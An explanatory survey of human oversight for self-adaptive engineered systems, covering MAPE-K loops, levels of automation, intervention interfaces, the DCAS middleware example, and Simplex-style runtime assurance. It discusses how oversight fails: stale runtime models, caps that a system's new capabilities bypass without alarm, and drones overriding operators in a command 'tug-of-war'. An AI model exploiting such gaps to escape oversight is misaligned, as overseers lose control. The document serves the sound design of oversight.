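# Human Oversight of Engineered Systems That Modify Themselves While Running

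## How a running system changes itself, and what overseeing it involves

A self-adaptive system is an engineered system that changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs, with little or no human help, to keep meeting its goals. A common example is a cloud service that adds servers when traffic rises. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, mention others, such as software that works around errors in outside services or defends itself against attack. Human oversight of such a system means people can see the changes it makes to itself and influence, limit or stop them. Most of the designs come from software engineering, while most of what we know about the people who supervise automatic equipment comes from human-factors research, the study of people at work with machines.

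Self-adaptation began as a way to reduce operators' work. In the early 2000s IBM launched an initiative called autonomic computing because computing installations were becoming too complex for people to manage by hand. It was named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the body without conscious effort. Operators would state high-level goals, and the system would configure, repair, optimise and protect itself. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a research roadmap, still treats purposeful human interaction as essential in systems built to reduce it, especially where users need to be able to trust the result.

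### The two principles and the MAPE-K loop

*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) sets out two principles that usually define a self-adaptive system. The external principle is that the system achieves its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human intervention. The internal principle is that it has two distinct parts, a managed system that does the work users want and a managing system that monitors and changes the managed system. In a sensor network, for example, the managed system collects the readings, and the managing system keeps the energy used to collect them as low as possible.

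The internal principle matters more for oversight because it gives engineers a boundary between where changes originate and where they take effect. An interaction point is a designed place where a person can see a change or the reasons for it, and can guide, limit, reverse or stop it. It can sit at that boundary or inside the managing system.

Most managing systems follow the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge). *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) illustrates it with a drone that flies missions on its own. The monitor step collects data about the drone and its surroundings. The analyse step determines whether anything needs to change, and in this example it detects that the drone is running low on energy and may crash. The plan step works out a response, which is to abandon the mission and land safely. The execute step carries out the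 plan. The monitor step then picks up the results, and the loop starts again.

Planning usually involves comparing options. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) describes a planner that uses the adaptation goals to select the best available option, then generates a plan for moving from the current configuration to the new one. All four steps read from and write to the knowledge store. According to *Embedded System Evolution in IoT System Development Based on MAPE-K Loop Mechanism* (2022), the store holds information such as the system's layout, its past logs and the policies it must follow. It typically also holds runtime models, which represent the system and its environment and which the managing system updates and consults as it operates.

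MAPE-K is a reference model that defines functions and leaves open how the code is arranged. Mahdavi Hezavehi notes that a single decision-making component may do both the analysis and the planning. In such a system, a person may have no chance to review the analysis before planning begins unless the engineers build in a pause between the two steps.

### Three depths of change

The shallowest kind of change, which engineers call parameter adaptation, gives a setting a new value and leaves the parts of the system as they were. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) describes an example in which battery-powered sensors send their readings by radio to a central gateway, and weather and other disturbances interfere with the signal. A managing system on the gateway can set the radio power to minimum, medium or maximum. More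 power means fewer lost data packets but drains the batteries faster. The network lasts five to eight years at minimum power, three to five at medium and one to three at maximum. With light interference and a demand of 5 packets per second, the managing system chooses the minimum. If demand rises to 20 packets per second, medium and maximum power would both be enough, and it chooses medium because the network will last longer. Here an overseer can understand the whole range of possible changes and check each choice against the goals.

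A deeper change adds, removes or replaces components, or alters the connections among them. *Adaptation and Abstract Runtime Models* (2018) calls this structural adaptation and reports that it raised several engineering challenges, while parameter adaptation had raised few. Structural adaptation is also harder to oversee, if only because it has so many possible results. Ten devices that can each connect to any one of three computers allow 59,049 arrangements, too many for anyone to review one at a time in advance. The kinds of change can also occur together, since *Self-Adaptive Systems in Organic Computing* (2018) points out that one adaptation can combine several techniques.

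The deepest kind of change is to the managing system itself. *On the Constituent Attributes of Software and Organisational Resilience* (2018) observes that ordinary MAPE loops usually cannot adjust their own logic; systems that can are called "meta-adaptive". One worked-out design is lifelong self-adaptation, which *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (2022) introduced for managing systems that rely on machine learning. It adds a layer on top of the managing system that looks for signs that the learning task has changed and, when it finds one, updates the learning models the managing system uses to make decisions. An operator or user may support the process where needed. Oversight becomes harder at this level because, once a managing system has changed how it makes decisions, its record of sensible choices is evidence about the earlier version and says little about the current one.

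*The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) proposes systems that respond to conditions their designers never anticipated. An "evolutionary engine" would run experiments in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and fetch new software components from online warehouses as needed. People would no longer be part of the evolution loop, although they could still set constraints or express a preference for one configuration over another. The paper presents this proposal as "an arguable opinion", and Weyns and Andersson describe their later architecture for the same purpose as partly speculative.

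### DCAS, a running example

The Data Acquisition and Control Service (DCAS) is a good system for trying out these distinctions. It is middleware, software that sits between devices and the applications that use their data. The company Critical Software developed it to collect sensor readings from equipment such as wind towers and solar panels. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) describes a simplified version and analyses it formally.

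Each device has a profile that fixes how often DCAS should read it. Computers called processor nodes fetch the readings and send them to a database. Every node runs polling processes, or pollers. A poller requests data from a device and can do nothing else until the device answers or a time limit runs out. This waiting is the main bottleneck. The first aim of DCAS is to maintain the number of requests it processes per second. The second is to use few active nodes, since each one costs a fixed amount per unit of time.

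DCAS can adapt in three ways. Rescheduling lowers the priority of devices that are slow to respond, so that pollers poll them less often and lose less time. Scaling up starts more pollers on a node that has processor time and memory to spare. Scaling out brings additional processor nodes into service, which is necessary when new devices join the network and the active nodes have no capacity left.

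Scaling out can happen by hand or automatically. By hand, an operator

1. determines which devices need to be attached to a node,
2. decides which of them can go to a node that is already active and which need a new one,
3. restarts the active nodes that have received devices, and
4. deploys and activates the new node or nodes.

This is slow and demanding work. The automatic version, which the researchers ran on a prototype, relies on nodes that someone has already deployed. It picks an inactive node, attaches waiting devices to it up to a fixed maximum, and switches it on. If some devices still have no node at the end, the routine returns a failure, which signals that more nodes may be needed.

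The automatic version is faster, but it can only attach new devices, not move those already attached to a node. An operator can move devices from an overloaded node to one that is half empty. The operator therefore has more configurations to choose from and can make better use of the hardware.

Rescheduling changes a setting, and scaling out changes the structure. Scaling up could count as either, depending on whether pollers are seen as components or as an adjustable number. None of the three alters the managing system.

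### What an overseer can do

An overseer may hold up to four distinct powers. To *observe* is to see a change, or the grounds for it, before or after it takes effect. To *guide* is to influence which change the managing system selects, for example by setting it to prioritise speed over cost. To *constrain* is to set a limit that no change may cross, such as a maximum number of active nodes. To *stop* is to halt a change or the process that produces changes, and engineers often pair this power with a way to reverse changes already made. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight similarly, as mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour.

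In practice, an operator may have some of these powers without the others. Someone with a good dashboard but no controls can only observe the system, while someone with an emergency switch and no dashboard can stop it but has little basis for knowing when to.

A human in the loop carries out or approves a step that the system needs before it can continue, while a human on the loop watches the system and steps in only when needed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these roles causally. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains that in their taxonomy the person in the loop is constitutive, because the process produces no output without that person's contribution. The person on the loop is corrective, because the process runs without them but they can prevent, modify or override its output. The operator who scales DCAS out by hand is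 in the loop, while an operator who watches the automatic version and can halt it is on the loop.

When DCAS is scaled out by hand, new devices wait until someone does it, whereas the automatic version makes the change even if nobody is watching. Neither is safer in general, since a delay can do as much damage as a bad change.

Usage is not settled, however. Baum and Laux treat oversight proper as a form of being on the loop, whereas *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the human in the loop as a common approach to oversight. It traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three separate sources: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. Writers probably disagree about whether a human in the loop makes a system safer partly because they have different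 roles in mind.

Human-factors researchers have their own, older terms. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic controller, monitors it and intervenes from time to time. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In shared control, a person and an automatic controller both act on the same task, at once or in turn. Some writers call taking turns "trading" and use "sharing" only for simultaneous control, as when a driver steers while the car also applies some force to the wheel.

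*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes overseers of AI systems as running an outer loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening around the inner loop in which the task gets done. An overseer who detects a risk but cannot deal with it can pass it on to someone else, such as a developer. A self-adaptive system overseen this way has at least three layers of activity, since its managing system already forms a loop around the managed one.

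### Levels and stages of automation

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are broad categories. A finer scale has been in use since 1978, when *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank) distinguished ten levels of automation in its review of how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table paraphrases the later, better-known version from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

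| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
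| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. A level 5 system acts only if the operator approves, while a level 6 system goes ahead unless the operator objects. From level 7 upwards, the operator has no say before the action, and the levels differ in how much the operator learns about it afterwards.

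A single number for the level of automation can obscure differences within a job, because a machine may do one part entirely and leave another to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each. The stages correspond closely to monitor, analyse, plan and execute, so the model transfers easily to self-adaptive systems. For instance, an engineer could automate all the monitoring and analysis in DCAS, have the software suggest where each device should go (level 4 for the selection stage), and leave the restarting of nodes to the operator. The scales classify such arrangements, but experiments are needed to find out how well people perform under them.

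### When the overseer's knowledge goes out of date

This vocabulary tends to assume that the supervised system does not change. The operator learns how it works, the designers install the displays and controls, and supervision relies on both. A self-adaptive system can undermine this kind of supervision in two ways.

An operator's knowledge of the system can go out of date. To scale DCAS out by hand, an operator has to know which devices are attached to which nodes. If the automatic routine has run several times since the operator last looked, an operator working from memory may send devices to a node that is already full. A display will help only if it is accurate, and displays often draw on the same runtime models that the managing system uses. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (2021) cautions that these models may need "non-trivial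 synchronisation" with the system being adapted. If synchronisation fails, the operator and the managing system will rely on the same wrong information, and neither will be well placed to correct the other.

Changes that extend what a system can do pose a larger problem. Weyns and Andersson describe the conditions for which designers built a system as its operational design domain (ODD). Formally, this is a set of working points (*u*, *c*), where *u* is the utility that the system provides and *c* is the context in which it provides it, such that each point satisfies the requirements and constraints of the design. If the system evolves, its domain becomes

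ODD(after) = ODD(initial) ∪ ODD(extension).

An overseer's training and experience relate to the initial domain and may not apply to the extension. Weyns and Andersson add that evolution can also alter or remove regions of the initial domain, in which case the overseer's knowledge is wrong as well as incomplete. They concede that the domain of a real system is often difficult or impossible to define completely, particularly when the system includes a component that learns.

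The interaction points can go out of date too. Weyns and Andersson imagine their sensor network evolving to carry up to 40 packets per second instead of the original 30, perhaps by gaining the ability to switch between radio settings. Suppose an overseer had earlier capped transmission power to protect the batteries. The cap would still apply after the change, but it would not cover the new radio settings, which might drain the batteries in another way. Because nothing would have broken, there might be no alarm. An approval step that applies to a fixed list of actions could likewise fail to cover an action the system acquires later.

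Engineers can reduce this risk by restricting what may change. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), for example, limits lifelong self-adaptation to the learning models and explicitly excludes changes to the software of the managed or managing system while it runs. This restriction was meant to limit the scope of the research, but it also helps oversight, because controls built into the surrounding software should stay connected when a model changes. The overseer would still have to find out how the new model behaves.

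## Designs that let people watch and guide a system's changes

Controls may no longer suit a system after it changes, so engineers need to plan the points where people interact with it together with the changes. Bellman, Landauer and Nelson (2008) argue in *Systems Engineering for Organic Computing* that this alters the engineer's job. Nobody can determine every characteristic of a self-modifying system in advance, but engineers can build in points where people evaluate, shape, deter or prevent particular behaviour. They then have to decide where each point goes and make sure people can trust what they see there.

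### Where interaction points can sit

A person can intervene at any handover between steps of the MAPE-K loop. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a self-parking car about to roll onto the soft ground around a tree. The driver could stand in front of the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle, tell the car to change direction at a greater distance from obstacles, or press a button each time it should turn. Herrmann calls these points of intervention sensing, deciding and acting, and they correspond roughly to monitoring, planning and execution.

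Readings pass through the monitor step, where a person can mark a sensor as faulty or supply something the sensors missed, such as the colour of a missing person's sweater. A correction this early affects everything that follows, but there may be far too many readings for anyone to check.

The analyse step produces a diagnosis, and this is a good place to catch mistakes because any plan based on a wrong diagnosis is suspect. In another of Herrmann's examples, maintenance software detects fluctuating pressure in a pump and warns that the pump is failing. The plant operator can check whether the pump is at risk before anyone orders a repair.

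The plan step produces candidate plans, ideally with their predicted effects. This is the operator's last chance to choose before the system changes, but the operator can choose only from the plans the software has generated. For example, the automatic scaling routine in DCAS cannot move devices between nodes, so an operator who approves its plans would never see that option unless the engineers added it.

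At the execute step, people can see the action taken and its result, and can halt the action partway, reverse it or do part of it by hand. People can also change the goals or runtime models in the knowledge store. A new goal affects every later pass through the loop, so changes to the store have the widest reach, though their effects may take a long time to show.

### What makes a point monitorable

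An interaction point is monitorable if its reports remain accurate after the system changes, reach a person in time, and do not depend on the part that is changing.

A DCAS dashboard with a fixed list of nodes can mislead even if every reading is correct, because it leaves out any nodes the system has added. Bellman and colleagues therefore want the instrumentation, meaning the sensors and software probes that report on a system's internal state, to change along with the system. They also warn against measuring everything. In a wireless network with many moving nodes, for example, messages that track the nodes' locations can use up the capacity needed for the messages people want to send. They recommend that most instruments report on the system's overall state and trends, while other processes check whether that overall view is still accurate.

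Timing is a separate problem. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, point out that a static snapshot of a running system can be stale within seconds or even milliseconds, while people need time to understand what they are looking at. Engineers can estimate how long a person has with a simple subtraction:

time to decide = time until harm − time to deliver the report − time to carry out the decision

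If people have less time than they need, the oversight point can still inform them, but it cannot give them a real say before the change.

Bellman and colleagues propose that the system adjust its own instruments and perhaps create new ones, which would help its reports keep up with changes in its structure. This conflicts with the requirement of independence, because a fault in the managing system could then corrupt both a change and the report of it. A reasonable compromise is to let the system add instruments while keeping a few simple measurements that it cannot alter. In DCAS, a separate program could count the readings that arrive in the database, which would reveal a drop in service whatever the managing system reported.

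People can misunderstand a system even when its reports are accurate. Damm, Hess and colleagues (2024) note in *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* that pilots' mistaken beliefs about an autopilot's state have led to several crashes.

### MAPE-K-HMT: people as partners in the loop

MAPE-K-HMT adds human-machine teaming to the MAPE-K loop, so that people and machines share information and plan together while the machine can still act by itself. Cleland-Huang and colleagues developed the framework with Drone Response, their system of small drones for emergencies such as river rescues.

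One example is a drone that has found someone in the water and could drop a flotation device. With a human in the loop, the drone would wait for instructions. With a human on the loop, it might start the delivery unless the operator cancelled it. In a team, the operator and the software would decide together, since a rescue boat may be about to reach the victim and a falling device could get in its way.

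The framework extends every step of the loop:

- **Monitor:** the system also collects data about the people involved, including their instructions, workload and response times.
- **Analyse:** live and historical displays show what the drones are doing, what they will do next and why they made earlier choices.
- **Plan:** people can change the mission's goals or plans. The software can also plan changes to its alerts if operators begin to respond more slowly.
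- **Execute:** people and drones each carry out their part, sometimes in close coordination.
- **Knowledge:** the store gains runtime models that support the people as well as the machine.

Eight "teaming factors" from earlier research guide these additions. Observability and predictability let people see what the machine is doing and anticipate what it will do. Directing attention helps the team notice problems, solution exploration helps it compare options, and adaptability helps it respond to the unexpected. Directability lets people redirect the machine. Calibrated trust depends on indications of how reliable the machine is in the current situation, and common ground means people and machine work from the same assumptions.

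Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe six runtime models from Drone Response. One combines the tasks of all active drones in a single diagram and marks each drone's current task with a coloured token. Another ranks alerts, always showing the essential ones and holding back others when the screen is full. An explanation model fills in a template with an event, the drone's response and the reason. For example, it can state that a drone descended eight metres in mist because visibility was poor. A fourth model enables only the controls that currently make sense, so an operator cannot request video from a drone that is flying home with its cameras off.

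The remaining two models deal with coordination. When a drone's vision software detects what may be a person, it calculates a confidence score, which is the probability that the classification is correct. It also calculates a reliability score, which allows for noisy images and for conditions unlike those in its training data. If reliability is low, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The drone sends an alert asking for help.
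2. An operator who is available watches the video and confirms or rejects the sighting.
3. If nobody responds within the waiting period, the system logs the failure to respond and the decision returns to the drone.

This keeps the search moving, but it leaves the decision to the software in exactly the cases where its score was low. If the battery allowed, the drone might do better to stay near the possible victim and repeat the alert.

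The other coordination model handles conflicting commands. Sunlight reflected from a river might confuse a drone's sensors and trigger an automatic landing. If the operator orders the drone to climb, the automatic behaviour resumes and it starts to land again. Because software reacts faster than people, it will often win such a "tug-of-war". As a simple remedy, Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest detecting the repeating cycle and restricting the drone's autonomy until a person restores it.

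MAPE-K-HMT handles timing well because it requires designers to set a refresh rate for each piece of data in every runtime model. It does less for independence because its explanations use information that each drone supplies about its own decisions. A drone that misreads its surroundings may therefore send a clear explanation that is wrong. Operators have some protection because they may be able to see the drone themselves and can take control with a hand-held radio controller.

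*Human–machine Teaming with Small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (2024), a later journal article, illustrates the framework in both simulated and physical settings. The examples come from the designers' own system and show that the framework is practical to build. Controlled comparisons would be needed to test whether it helps people oversee drones better. Cleland-Huang and colleagues caution that human–machine partnerships may look quite different in other fields, such as those with a single operator or stricter safety demands.

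### The observer/controller architecture: people set the goals

Researchers in Organic Computing try to give technical systems some of the adaptability of living things. These systems often consist of many parts, such as robots or traffic lights, that follow local rules and organise themselves. Supervising each part is rarely feasible, and the parts' combined behaviour can surprise even their designers. In *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*, Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006) set out a design that lets such a system organise itself but allows corrective action when the overall behaviour goes wrong.

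One design places an observer and a controller above the self-organising system. The observer measures selected attributes of the parts and condenses them into a few indicators of how the whole system is performing. The controller compares these indicators with goals that people have set and adjusts the system if its behaviour is outside the acceptable range. The observer then measures the effect. In versions that learn, one level of the controller improves its responses during operation, while another tests alternatives in a simulation before they are used. If the observer and controller fail, the system underneath should keep running, though probably less well.

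The observer does roughly the work of the monitor and analyse steps, and the controller does roughly that of the plan and execute steps. A person interacts with the system mainly through its goals. Because there are far fewer goals than parts, one person can direct a very large system. But goals alone do not give enough control. Schmeck (2008) defines a controllable system as one that lets people observe its essential parameters and modify its behaviour from outside. By that definition, the person also needs to see the observer's indicators and be able to act on them.

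The indicators deserve as much scrutiny as the goals. The controller for a network of traffic lights could meet a goal of a short average wait by holding a quiet side street at red for ten minutes at a time. The engineer would notice the problem only if an indicator showed the longest wait.

Bellman and colleagues favour a more flexible relationship in which people and the system negotiate its goals. The developers supply the initial goals, and the system assesses whether they are adequate and consistent, then changes them according to the outcome of the negotiation. This could reveal conflicts between goals early. But effective oversight would require people to have the final say, because a system that could decide its own goals would also determine what counts as a failure.

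### Intervention interfaces: people step in for a while

In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) present an approach for the common case in which automation works well nearly all the time and watching it continuously would be tedious and ineffective. They define an intervention as a user's action that diverts an automated system from its predefined behaviour while it is running. An intervention interface keeps people unobtrusively aware of what the system is doing, suggests ways to intervene, and lets them change its behaviour with immediate effect.

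The change in a person's role as a system becomes more autonomous can be described by granularity of control, meaning how many actions the person needs to take to get the desired result. A driver parking an ordinary car assesses and corrects its movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With parking assistance, the driver only chooses a space and starts the procedure. With a fully autonomous car, the driver gets out and the car finds a space. When the person intervenes, they briefly return to finer control.

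Schmidt and Herrmann propose six design principles:

- People should be able to predict and understand automated behaviour.
- The options for intervening should be visible.
- People should be able to explore interventions safely, for example through a preview.
- Both automated actions and interventions should be easy to reverse.
- The system should demand as little attention as possible.
- It should be clear how person and machine share control.

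People need feedback to notice unexpected behaviour, but constant feedback takes up the attention that automation was meant to save. Self-adaptation makes this balance harder to strike, because behaviour that was predictable last month may not be now. One answer is to keep routine feedback unobtrusive and make it more prominent for a while after each significant change.

### Herrmann's six levels of intervention

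Herrmann later extended the approach from processes under continuous control, such as driving, to decisions about individual cases, such as orders in a warehouse. His taxonomy ranks interventions by the mental effort they require, especially how much planning they involve.

| Level | Continuous control | Decisions about cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the process for a set time or until the situation changes: stop parking while children pass | Reject a decision until new information arrives or a deadline passes: delay an order until a storm is over |
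| 2 | Take over detailed control for a while: drive past a construction site by hand | Reject or modify the decision in the current case: enter special requirements in an emergency |
| 3 | Change data, thresholds or rules to influence the process temporarily: drive more slowly through attractive scenery | Make such a change for the current case: stop treating certain goods as a priority |
| 4 | Change parameters or rules to explore the effect: raise an alarm threshold and see whether it prevents a needless alarm | Explore the effect on the current case: avoid a route to see whether deliveries arrive faster |
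| 5 | Change parameters or rules for a future period: reduce garden watering for several days | Make such a change for certain future cases: delay some orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Influence one or more processes while allowing for side effects on others: postpone several household tasks until there is solar power | Influence several connected cases: hold an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

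A higher level does not mean more power. Taking the wheel at level 2 gives the driver complete control, while reducing the watering at level 5 is a minor adjustment that requires more foresight. The same action can belong to different levels, depending on its purpose. The plant operator who rejects a warning about a pump is at level 1. If she raises the warning threshold and checks whether the new threshold would still have caught earlier failures, she is at level 4.

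Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and has not tested them in experiments. The boundaries between levels are not always sharp. He counts a short command such as "slow down" as level 2, but gives driving more slowly through a scenic area as an example of level 3. He reports that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface, only isolated features such as the party setting on a heating system. Laboratory tests would be difficult because people intervene when rare problems arise, and researchers cannot easily anticipate or reproduce these problems.

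### Why interventions end, and what happens if the system has changed

Herrmann treats every intervention as temporary, largely because people forget to turn back on what they have switched off. Some truck drivers switch off automatic braking to avoid unwanted stops, such as when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Schmidt and Herrmann report that drivers who then forget to switch it on again regularly cause accidents. An intervention button would suspend the braking for a preset time and then restore it with a clear signal.

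An intervention differs from an emergency stop in that the system stays active in the background, ready to resume. A stop button shuts the process down, and restarting it may be slow and expensive, so operators may hesitate to press it and let a poor process continue.

An intervention changes a system's behavior temporarily, while a reconfiguration changes it permanently. Herrmann illustrates this with an office coffee machine that has a knob for adding extra water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup and a reconfiguration if it affects every later cup. If nearly everyone adds water, the office should consider changing the standard setting. Repeated use of the same intervention is a sign that the system needs a permanent change, and Herrmann wants people to decide whether and how to make it.

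The distinction is harder to apply to systems that reconfigure themselves, because it assumes there is a normal state to return to. Suppose a DCAS operator pauses automatic scaling for an hour. During that time, the system may start more pollers and change how often it reads some devices. When scaling resumes, the system is no longer as the operator left it. The distinction still works if "temporary" describes the operator's instruction, which expires on time whatever else has changed, rather than the state of the system.

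Moving devices between nodes by hand raises a further difficulty, because the devices stay where they are after the intervention ends. Herrmann's account still fits, because he allows an intervention to have lasting effects on the outcome as long as it does not permanently alter the automated system itself. In a self-adaptive system, that means leaving the managing system as it was. Moving devices meets this condition because it changes the managed system but not the rules for future scaling.

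The distinction no longer holds when a managing system learns from interventions. *Self-Adaptive Systems in Organic Computing* describes an architecture in which a "reflective" layer modifies the system's own adaptation logic. If such a layer used operators' actions as training data, a one-hour exception could permanently influence later decisions without anyone choosing this. Herrmann sees benefits in learning from interventions, but says that designers can require an expert to approve retraining before it takes effect. Self-modifying systems should probably require this approval by default. When an intervention ends, the interface should list what changed while it was active, and the timer that ends it should run outside the part being adapted.

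Herrmann would also let a system end a person's intervention if it might lead to danger. This could save someone who had made a dangerous mistake, but it also makes the person's control depend on the software's assessment of danger, which may itself have changed.

### Three interaction points for DCAS

The table specifies three interaction points for DCAS. The times are illustrative and would need adjusting to a real installation.

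| | Adding a node | Polling a slow device less often | Changing the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Place in the loop** | Between plan and execute | After execute | Knowledge store |
| **What the operator sees** | Waiting devices, the proposed node and allocation, the load on every active node, and the added cost | The device's recent response times, its old and new polling rates, and the readings that will be lost | Current targets for requests per second and active nodes, how often the system missed each, and a simulation of last week under the proposed targets |
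| **What the operator can alter** | The choice of node, the allocation or the whole plan; the operator can also move devices by hand | The polling rate for this device, or the threshold for counting devices as slow, for up to 24 hours | Either target and the priority between them |
| **Time available** | Five minutes | The change takes effect at once, and the operator can reverse it at any time | No deadline |
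| **If nobody answers** | The plan goes ahead, and the system logs it for the next shift to review | After 24 hours the old rate returns, and the system tests the device again | The existing goals remain |

The five-minute limit for deciding whether to add a node comes from the subtraction given earlier. If new devices can go unread for ten minutes before the gap in the data matters, and activating a node takes three minutes, seven remain. Allowing five for the decision leaves two for delivering the alert and for any delays.

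When nobody responds, what the system does should depend on the consequences of waiting. It should go ahead and switch on another node by default, because an unnecessary node costs money until someone switches it off, whereas unread devices may leave permanent gaps in the data. It should also poll a slow device less often without waiting for approval, because the device is already holding up a poller, but this change should expire so that a temporary fault doesn't reduce the data indefinitely. The system's goals should change only if someone explicitly chooses to change them, because this would affect every future decision and is seldom urgent. If the routine fails because no inactive node is left, an unanswered alert should go to a second person.

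To keep the system monitorable, the display should query each node for the devices it is serving instead of relying on the managing system's model. It should also rebuild its list of nodes each time, so that new ones appear automatically.

The approval step should apply to any change to which node serves a device, whatever routine produces it. If DCAS later became able to move devices between nodes, its plans would also go to the operator for approval.

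### Will people become a bottleneck?

Engineers introduced self-adaptation to reduce operators' work, so adding human oversight may seem to defeat the purpose. An operator who spent two minutes on each of 200 daily changes would need six hours and forty minutes a day. Herrmann accepts that users with several automated processes have neither the time nor the capacity to control each one in detail.

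He argues that people should set the goals, let the system handle routine changes and deal only with exceptions, instead of trying to handle every change. If one in twenty of those 200 changes needed attention, the operator's work would fall to 20 minutes a day. If the same exception keeps returning, someone should reconfigure the system instead of intervening again. Damm and colleagues describe a similar shift across many automated systems, from low-level control towards joint analysis, reasoning and planning.

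Having people review only the exceptions is a good way to limit their workload, but it depends on the exceptions reaching them. A drone can send an alert when its reliability score is low, but it will carry on without one if it is wrong and its score is high. People therefore also need to check a sample of the routine changes, and some of their measurements should come from outside the managing system.

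Handling only the exceptions is also harder than doing the same work regularly. People who only watch automation can lose awareness and skill, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, and the cases that reach them are likely to be difficult. Giving them more time to respond may help, as may a display that shows recent changes along with the current problem.

Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an automated decision only if their organisation supports them. An operator who expects blame for delaying a change will probably approve it, however good the interface is. Herrmann recommends clear rules about who may intervene and when, a record of each intervention and the reason for it, and regular team discussion of these records.

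## Designs that limit, reverse or stop a system's changes

An interaction point helps only if somebody responds to it in time. Engineers can also build limits that hold when nobody is watching, so that people decide beforehand how far a system may go. These limits can restrict what the system does, however it has changed itself, or the changes themselves.

### Simplex: an unverified controller with a verified fallback

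The Simplex architecture lets a system run control software that nobody has been able to verify. It combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to modify control software safely and reliably during operation. Sha (2001) described the underlying principle as "using simplicity to control complexity".

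*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. In its example, engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a faster and more complicated program. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would still be correct if a person took that program's place.

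Flight control is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is right. Sha proposes checking instead whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that the command leads to. If it could, the system accepts the command. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while the secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747, which by 2008 had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

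### When the switch has to act

Runtime assurance is the general name for mechanisms that check a controller's commands during operation and override the unsafe ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. The safe set contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules, given what its controller and brakes or motors can do. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is not in the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

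The switch has to use the safe set. If *x* is the current state, *u* the command from the unverified controller and *F*(*x*, *u*) the predicted state one step later, the rule is:

apply *u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in the safe set; otherwise apply the backup command.

The car makes a convenient numerical case. Let *d* be its distance from the wall in metres and *v* its speed towards the wall in metres per second, and suppose it can speed up or brake by at most 1 metre per second every second. It then needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so a state is safe if

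*d* ≥ *v*²/2.

Say the car is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 1.8 metres per second. The unverified controller keeps commanding full acceleration, and the switch checks each command a tenth of a second ahead.

| Check | Predicted distance | Predicted speed | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.815 m | 1.9 m/s | 1.805 m | Accept |
| Second | 1.620 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.000 m | Reject and brake |

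The car is 1.815 metres from the wall when the switch rejects the second command, and full braking stops it one centimetre short. If the switch had waited one more step, the car could not have stopped in time, even though it would still have been more than a metre and a half from the wall. A real design would add a buffer for sensor and model errors.

Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, so the system has little to calculate while it runs. For complicated systems, this may be impossible, or the resulting set may leave out many safe states. Alternatively, the system can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation is better suited to a changing environment or model, since only its parameters need updating, but its predictions are more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend.

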